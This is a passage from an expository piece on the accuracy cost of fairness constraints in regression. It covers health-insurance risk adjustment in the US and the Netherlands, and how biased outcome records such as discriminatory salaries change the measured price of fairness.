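- The weighted constraint leaves a share α of the original gap.
- The covariance constraint caps the covariance between group membership and the residual, y − f(x).
- The mean residual penalty adds λ × (difference between the groups' average residuals)² to the sum of squared errors.
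- The net compensation penalty adds λ × (the group's average underpayment), without squaring it.

The data came from 100,000 people aged 21 to 63 with private or employer insurance. The formula predicted each person's spending in 2016 from age, sex and 62 groups of diagnoses recorded in 2015. The undercompensated group was people with a mental health or substance use disorder. They made up 13.8 per cent of the sample and cost $11,520 a year on average, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. The diagnosis groups in the Medicare formula would have identified only 2.6 per cent of the sample as having such a disorder.

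Zink and Rose report R² (the share of variance explained), and MSE is proportional to 1 − R², so the price of the average constraint is

(1 − 0.124) / (1 − 0.129) = 1.006.

The table gives results from five-fold cross-validation, with each method at its fairest setting among those tried.

| Method | R² | MSE ratio | Net compensation, group | Net compensation, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 12.9% | 1 | −$1,872 | +$293 |
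| Mean residual penalty, λ = 30,000 | 12.8% | 1.001 | −$1,208 | +$188 |
| Weighted constraint, α = 0.2 | 12.6% | 1.003 | −$411 | +$62 |
| Net compensation penalty, λ = 10,000 | 12.5% | 1.005 | −$232 | +$34 |
| Average constraint | 12.4% | 1.006 | −$46 | +$4 |
| Covariance constraint | 12.4% | 1.006 | −$46 | +$4 |

The average constraint removed 98 per cent of the underpayment and raised the MSE by 0.6 per cent.

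The squared penalty can't overshoot, but it is weak at these settings because the squared errors add up over all members while the penalty is a single average. A larger λ would close more of the gap. The unsquared penalty keeps rewarding higher payments after the gap has closed. At λ = 30,000 it led to large overpayments for the group, and R² fell to 9 per cent, which corresponds to an MSE ratio of 1.045. Zink and Rose suggest setting λ to a tenth of the sample size.

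The covariance constraint gave the same results whether the cap was 20 or 80 per cent of the original covariance, though loosening a cap would normally change the results. The paper's formula for the optimisation compares a sum over all members with a limit meant for an average. This would make even the loosest cap almost as strict as a cap of zero, which would explain the identical results.

### Why the price looks so small

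Medical spending varies so much between individuals that a change in group averages barely affects the MSE. Predicting the same amount for everyone would give a ratio of only 1.15 on these data. In the diabetes example, if costs within each row have a standard deviation of $18,000, the constraint raises the MSE by 1.5 per cent but causes an overpayment of $5,600 for each person who has only diabetes. A regulator therefore has to check the average payments for other groups as well as the MSE.

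The price can also be very high. Zink and Rose ran simulations in which the formula left out interactions between features that affected both costs and group membership. In one, with samples of 10,000, the average constraint lowered R² from 56.6 to −31.2 per cent, an MSE ratio of 3.0, so the formula predicted worse than a constant. In another, where the formula also lacked some relevant features, the ratio was 13. The ceiling of 1/(1 − R²) on the price of parity (2.3 in the first simulation) doesn't apply here, because a constant underpays for any group with above-average costs.

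Milder corrections raised the MSE much less. In the first simulation, closing a fifth of the gap raised it by 8 per cent. The unsquared penalty gave reasonable compromises between accuracy and fairness in the simulations, while the average constraint often did badly when the formula had the wrong form. The small loss of accuracy in the insurance data is therefore specific to those data and that group, and a regulator would have to measure the loss again for another group.

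### Correcting several groups

If total payments stay fixed, extra money for one group has to come from others. In the simulations, correcting one group generally neither helped nor harmed a second, partly overlapping one. Zink and Rose cite earlier work by Bergquist, Layton, McGuire and Rose, who changed the spending data before fitting the formula. Raising payments for mental illness improved the fit for most of the other groups they checked and made it slightly worse only for people with heart disease. But Zink and Rose regard balancing a growing number of groups as an unsolved problem, and they add that the choice of groups may favour large ones with well-funded advocates.

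In later work, Rose and her co-authors imposed constraints for four undercompensated chronic conditions at once in the payment formula for the Marketplaces, where Americans buy individual insurance. Stanford FSI's *Improving the Performance of Health Plan Payment Systems* describes how they combined these constraints with automatic variable selection and reinsurance, which covers part of very high costs. This combination allowed the formula to use far fewer variables and fit the data as well or better.

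In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025) let one person belong to several groups and give each group its own penalty weight. For numerical outcomes, they penalise the difference in average residuals between each group and a reference group, but they test the method only on yes/no outcomes. Among 67,901 patients with kidney disease, the unpenalised model identified a smaller share of future kidney failures among Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients than among white patients. The best penalised versions cut the average gap from 7 percentage points to 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. A gap of 10 points remained for Asian patients, who made up 2 per cent of the sample, and the versions that nearly closed that gap missed more kidney failures overall.

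### The Dutch constraint

The Netherlands has used constrained regression in its national payment formula since 2024. Health minister Ernst Kuipers announced the plan to parliament in June 2023 (Ministerie van VWS, *ex ante vormgeving risicovereveningsmodel 2024*, 2023), and a later paper of the lower house contains the final decision (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

The constraint separates people whose spending on medicines outside hospital was in the top quarter at least once in the previous three years from everyone else. Average payments must match average costs in both groups. In 2022 and 2023 the formula had used the same division as an ordinary input, which already made average payments accurate for both groups. Using it as a constraint raises the payments attached to other signs of illness, so it also helps chronically ill people whom the medicine data don't identify.

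Kuipers reported that the constraint roughly halved the overpayment for people who choose a higher deductible, who tend to be healthy. Plans with healthier members no longer gained financially on average. He considered the main drawback to be that payments no longer matched average costs for the groups already in the formula, such as age bands, but he thought the gain for chronically ill people was worth it.

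*Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* tested constraints of different strengths on a 2016 formula, and this side effect grew as the constraint became stricter. Under the strictest constraint, insurers received €548 too much for the average person with a condition in the formula and €183 too little for the average person without one. A regulator can therefore limit the overpayment by closing only part of the original gap.

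Van Kleef, van Vliet and Panturu (2024), in *Vervolgonderzoek constrained regression*, added constraints for age and for social and economic characteristics to the Dutch formula. Predicted costs were accurate on average for the newly constrained groups, and measures of individual fit hardly changed. But in the two versions with social and economic constraints, plans with higher predicted costs again tended to do worse financially, a problem the original constraint had removed. The ministry's advisory committee dropped both versions.

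In the United States, constrained regression is still a proposal. Medicare Advantage payments were based on least squares in August 2025 (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025, *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*). To replace the formula altogether, Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues developed an alternative to the diagnosis-based score that the federal agency CMS uses to adjust payments for more than 65 million people (2026, *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*). For the Marketplaces, CMS calculates risk scores with linear regression, then moves money from insurers with low average risk to those with high average risk (Brookings, *CMS should abandon its “two-stage” risk adjustment estimation proposal*).

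### Payments that depend on diagnosis codes

Insurers and doctors can respond to a new formula by recording more diagnoses or more severe ones, which is called upcoding. A constraint can make upcoding more profitable. In the diabetes example, it raises the extra payment for a diabetes code from $6,900 to $12,400. In Zink and Rose's data, the covariance constraint raised the payment for schizophrenia by 180 per cent, the largest relative increase for any condition.

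One reply is that a constraint adds no new code for insurers to claim, whereas a group indicator would. Payment changes can also be small. When Reitsma and colleagues applied constraints to Medicare data, the median payment for a condition fell by $14, and half of all changes were between −$68 and +$30. But small changes don't remove the existing incentive, and the study did not model how insurers would respond. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026) is one example of continuing research on the underlying problem.

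The Dutch constraint uses spending on medicines instead of diagnoses, but using past spending also creates incentives. With additional age constraints, the formula relied more on earlier use of care. Van Kleef and colleagues list weaker incentives to control prices and volumes among the drawbacks. It is uncertain how much this would change insurers' behaviour.

### When past spending is too low

Net compensation uses recorded spending as the target. If a group has trouble getting care, its spending is low and the formula can appear to overpay for that group. Reitsma and colleagues found this pattern among 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare. Requiring zero net compensation would have cut payments for Black beneficiaries by $691 per person.

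They instead set higher targets by fitting a regression to white beneficiaries only and using it to predict what members of other groups would have spent with the same access to care. The table shows the extra payment needed to reach these targets.

| Group | Average spending | Net compensation before | Extra payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | −$448 | $300 |
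| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | $5,868 | +$1,513 | $604 |
| Black | $7,734 | +$691 | $518 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | +$1,088 | $513 |

Constrained regression met all four targets and lowered R² from 12.7 to 12.6 per cent, an MSE ratio of about 1.001. Post-processing, which adds the extra amount directly to each member's payment, left R² at 12.7 per cent. It keeps the total unchanged by taking about $68 from the payment for each white beneficiary, which is already $129 too low under the formula.

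Reitsma and colleagues see an advantage in constrained regression because it raises payments for conditions that are more common in the four groups, which also benefits other people with those conditions. It generally raises payments in poorer counties more than post-processing does. Post-processing gives every member of a group the same extra amount, whatever their health or circumstances.

The targets may still be too low. The regression compares people with the same number of diagnoses, so it treats someone with an undiagnosed illness as healthy. More fundamentally, a higher payment goes to the insurer, which may not spend it on the intended patients. Reitsma and colleagues therefore want other policies alongside the new formula to make sure insurers use the money to reduce disparities in care.

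## Biased outcome records and the true cost of fairness

The price of fairness measures error against recorded outcomes. Those records can be biased, as when health spending understates a group's need for care. If employers underpaid one group for years, their salary records contain that discrimination, and a model that accurately predicts the records reproduces it. Part of the measured price then comes from no longer reproducing the discrimination.

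### The salary example with a different target

In the salary example, predictions average 45 in group A and 55 in group B, and exact parity adds 25 to the MSE. Suppose the two groups have the same distribution of merit, meaning the salary a person's work would earn under group B's pay rule. Then group A's recorded salaries are 10 too low.

The predictor that best fits the records predicts 10 below merit for everyone in group A and is correct for group B. Leaving out noise, its average squared error against merit is (100 + 0)/2 = 50. The parity predictor raises group A's predictions by 5 and lowers group B's by 5, so every prediction is 5 below merit and the error is 25. Switching to the parity predictor therefore reduces the error against merit by 25, even though it increases the error against the records by the same amount.

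Parity removes the gap between the groups, but the predictions are still too low overall because parity averages group A's number, which is too low, with group B's, which is right. To match merit, the company would have to add 10 to every prediction in group A and leave group B unchanged. This also satisfies parity, but it adds 50 to the error measured against the records.

At α = 1/4, predictions are 7.5 below merit for group A and 2.5 below for group B, so the error against merit is 31.25. For any α, this error is 25 + 25α. Halving the unfairness (α = 1/2) therefore achieves half of the possible improvement and raises the measured error by only 2.1.

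If the records are right and the groups really differ by 10, the result reverses. The table gives the error measured against the true outcomes under four assumptions.

| Assumption about the records | Best fit to the records | α = 1/4 | Exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's are 10 too low | 50 | 31.25 | 25 |
| Group A's are 5 too low, group B's 5 too high | 25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Group A's are 5 too low, and the other 5 is a real difference | 12.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
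| All are right | 0 | 6.25 | 25 |

All four rows have the same records, so they also have the same measured curve and the same Price of Fairness, 1.33. If only group A's records are wrong, exact parity reduces the true error when bias accounts for more than half of the gap. The point on the curve with the lowest true error removes exactly the part of the gap that comes from bias.

Chzhen and Schreuder's linear model includes a fixed pay difference between groups, which they call a "systematic group-dependent bias". If the difference is in fact bias, exact parity loses accuracy only because its predictions depart from biased records. But the loss would be the same if the difference reflected something real that the data don't capture.

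Whether a record is biased also depends on what the prediction is for. A bank that wants to know if someone can repay a loan needs the person's actual salary, even if that salary reflects discrimination, while a company that sets pay needs a measure of merit. Property tax is a harder case. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* uses sale prices as the true values of homes, but cites a finding that appraisals put homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods as much as 23 per cent below comparable homes elsewhere. Moving assessments towards the low sale prices would still make the tax fairer, because assessors tend to overvalue these homes for tax.

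### Experiments where the truth is known

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the argument on yes/no classification. Real data rarely include unbiased labels, so they simulated the bias. Each person had a true label and a recorded one, and a single setting controlled how likely bias was to affect the recorded label. They generated some datasets with true labels that did not depend on the group. For others, they treated the reoffending labels in the COMPAS data as true and added bias. They also dropped cases from the COMPAS test data until the groups had equal reoffending rates.

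Wick and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and three fair ones on the biased labels, and averaged the results over ten datasets or random splits. On COMPAS, with the bias setting at 0.25, fairer classifiers were less accurate against the biased labels but more accurate against the true ones. The fair classifiers' advantage grew with the amount of bias. When the real difference between the COMPAS groups was left in place, fairness reduced true accuracy at low levels of added bias and improved it only once the added bias was large enough. The salary example has a similar turning point at half the gap.

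The main result of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) depends on the assumption that the groups are equal, and Wick and colleagues say readers should reject their conclusions for data where that assumption fails. Even when the assumption holds, the result isn't guaranteed, since a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies parity. According to NeurIPS's review page, the reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with its experiments.

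Better evidence comes from real data with two sets of labels. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used records of 856 school students that included both their actual school results and people's guesses of those results. They trained classifiers on the guesses and tested them on both. Fairer classifiers agreed less with the guesses but predicted the actual results better. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a benchmark with biased labels can rank methods in the wrong order. This is one small dataset, and Defrance and colleagues note that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

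### Where parity repairs the wrong thing

In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues kept the label bias at 20 per cent but changed who was in the training data, making positive cases rarer in the protected group. Two of the fair classifiers then overcorrected and became unfair to the other group.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Biased labels leave the mix of people in the data unchanged, so a model that satisfies parity on the data also satisfies it in the population. Biased selection changes the mix. Suppose half the women and half the men at the university should have a predicted grade of 60, and the rest 50. If half of the stronger women are missing from the data, the remaining women average 53.3 and the men 55. A correct model shows a gap of 1.7 points on these data, and forcing that gap to zero would favour women over equally able men. The third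 fair classifier avoided this problem by enforcing parity on unlabelled people from the whole population. A company that uses the barycentre method should likewise compute its ranks from all applicants, not only those it hired.

Parity also works less well when the bias falls unevenly within a group. In a lending simulation, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that parity removed every measured disparity when the bias shifted all women's outcomes by the same amount, but that this doesn't hold for label bias in general. In the salary example, suppose employers had underpaid only the mothers in group A. The best fair predictor keeps the order of predictions within each group, so it would still predict a lower salary for a mother than for an equally skilled woman without children.

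Biased records distort fairness rules based on prediction errors even more, because these rules use the records to measure fairness. The best fit to the salary records has an MSE of 75 in both groups, so it meets any ceiling of 75 or more, although every prediction in group A is 10 below merit. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) measured this effect in models that outline objects in pictures. As the share of corrupted labels rose from 50 to 75 per cent on one dataset, the measured gap in accuracy between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

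### The case against assuming bias

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, deny that the trade-off results from how researchers frame the problem. They argue that accurate predictions can satisfy parity only where groups do not differ in the target population. If the data are wrong, they recommend a more representative sample or a better model. In their view, calling a true value "biased" because it differs between groups confuses what is with what ought to be. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, make nearly the opposite complaint, that researchers take a conflict between accuracy and fairness for granted.

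Poe and El Mestari are right that a difference in outcomes is not in itself evidence of a faulty record. But their remedy doesn't help when the outcome measures the wrong thing. If salaries are discriminatory, even a perfectly representative sample gives a precise estimate only of those salaries, not of what people would have been paid without discrimination.

Their objection is stronger against anyone who assumes bias without evidence. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove that for yes/no decisions there are always ideal distributions under which a fair classifier is also the most accurate. They take this as a reason to measure accuracy on unbiased data. But such a distribution need not describe the real world. In regression, any predictor becomes optimal if we assume its predictions are the true averages. A company that wanted to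 raise group A's predictions by 20 could justify this by assuming the group's records are 20 too low.

The data can rule out some assumptions. In an example from Favier and colleagues, these are the shares of men and women with a positive label:

| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 | 0 |
| Master's | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Doctorate | 1 | 2/3 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 |

At every level of education, the share of women with a positive label is two thirds of the share of men. This would fit if equally educated women and men deserved the same labels but a third of the deserving women were turned down. It would not fit if the same overall share of each group deserved a positive label, assuming that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. Under that assumption, the men's labels must all be right, because every man with a doctorate has a positive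 label and every man with a bachelor's has a negative one. At most a third of the deserving women can have a wrong label, so at most 15 of the 37 women (41 per cent) deserve a positive one, compared with 71 per cent of the men.

Favier and colleagues show that whenever one bias process fits the data, others do too, and that choosing between them requires outside information. Salaries help less than yes/no labels in narrowing the choice, because the share of yes labels can't exceed 1 and salaries have no such upper limit. Underpaying a group by 10 can produce exactly the same records as a real difference of 10 between groups.

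### Evidence from outside the records

In an audit, researchers measure unequal treatment directly by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's group, such as the name. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) cites randomised studies in which evaluators scored résumés from one group lower. Suppose an audit found that employers offer group A 4,000 euros less for the same application. If the rest of the gap reflects merit and group B's pay is right, the best choice is α = 0.36, which closes four tenths of the gap. The error against merit is then 4, compared with 8 for the best fit to the records and 13 under exact parity. But an audit doesn't show whether group A is underpaid or group B overpaid, and it misses earlier discrimination, for example in promotions.

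Other variables may account for part of the gap. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) gives the example of a group that earns less because it works fewer hours. The company can check the hours, but it still has to decide whether they are a legitimate reason for lower pay.

Auditing existing data also requires knowing who belongs to which group. American auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that the effects measured with these estimates are mixtures of the true ones. If the estimate is right for 80 per cent of each group in the salary example, the gap of 10 appears as 6, and the price of parity appears as 9 instead of 25.

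Another approach is to find a better measure of the outcome for at least some people. A company could score work samples without names and compare the scores with its managers' ratings. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) adapts signal detection theory, a method from psychology, for comparisons of this kind. The method measures separately how well raters tell good cases from bad ones and how readily they give a favourable rating. Requiring less evidence to rate one group favourably would indicate bias.

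When every available measure is flawed, combining several may help. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020) applied this to health data in which cost was a poor measure of Black patients' need for care. Correcting the cost prediction for race only slightly reduced the difference in chronic conditions between Black and white patients with the same risk score. The paper then treated health as an unobserved variable that affects costs, chronic conditions and other measures, and used regression to predict it from earlier patient data. This largely removed the difference.

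The model assumes that the errors in the measures are independent once true health is known. If poor access to care lowers both spending and the number of diagnoses, the errors are correlated and the estimate of health is still biased. Repeating the same flawed measurement doesn't remove the bias either. Averaging five years of salaries with independent noise would cut the noise variance from 75 to 15 but leave the underpayment at 10. The Price of Fairness for exact parity would rise from 1.33 to 2.67, although the discrimination had not changed.

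### What a steep curve can reveal

Agarwal and colleagues' advice to check the data when the curve is steep makes sense, but a curve can be steep because of biased outcomes, a real difference between groups or low noise. Biased records can also produce a flat curve, because noisier salaries would flatten it without changing the underpayment.

More data of the same kind may not help. In classification experiments, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that wrong labels for a disadvantaged group harmed fairness considerably more than having few cases from that group did.

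Better features can reduce the trade-off if fairness is defined in terms of prediction errors. Dutta and colleagues trace the trade-off to features that separate qualified from unqualified people less clearly in one group, and work out when additional features reduce it. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* found the same kind of benefit in property assessment, where unfairness means overvaluing cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Across 2,059 counties, it compared models that used three property characteristics with models that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in all but one of these.

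Better features can't eliminate the error that demographic parity adds for an aware predictor. The best aware predictor always matches each group's recorded average, so the gap between its group averages stays at 10 however much the company learns about its applicants. Only a different outcome measure can change that gap. If the company scored merit in a way that reduced the difference between the groups to 2 at every rank, exact parity would add 1 to the MSE instead of 25.
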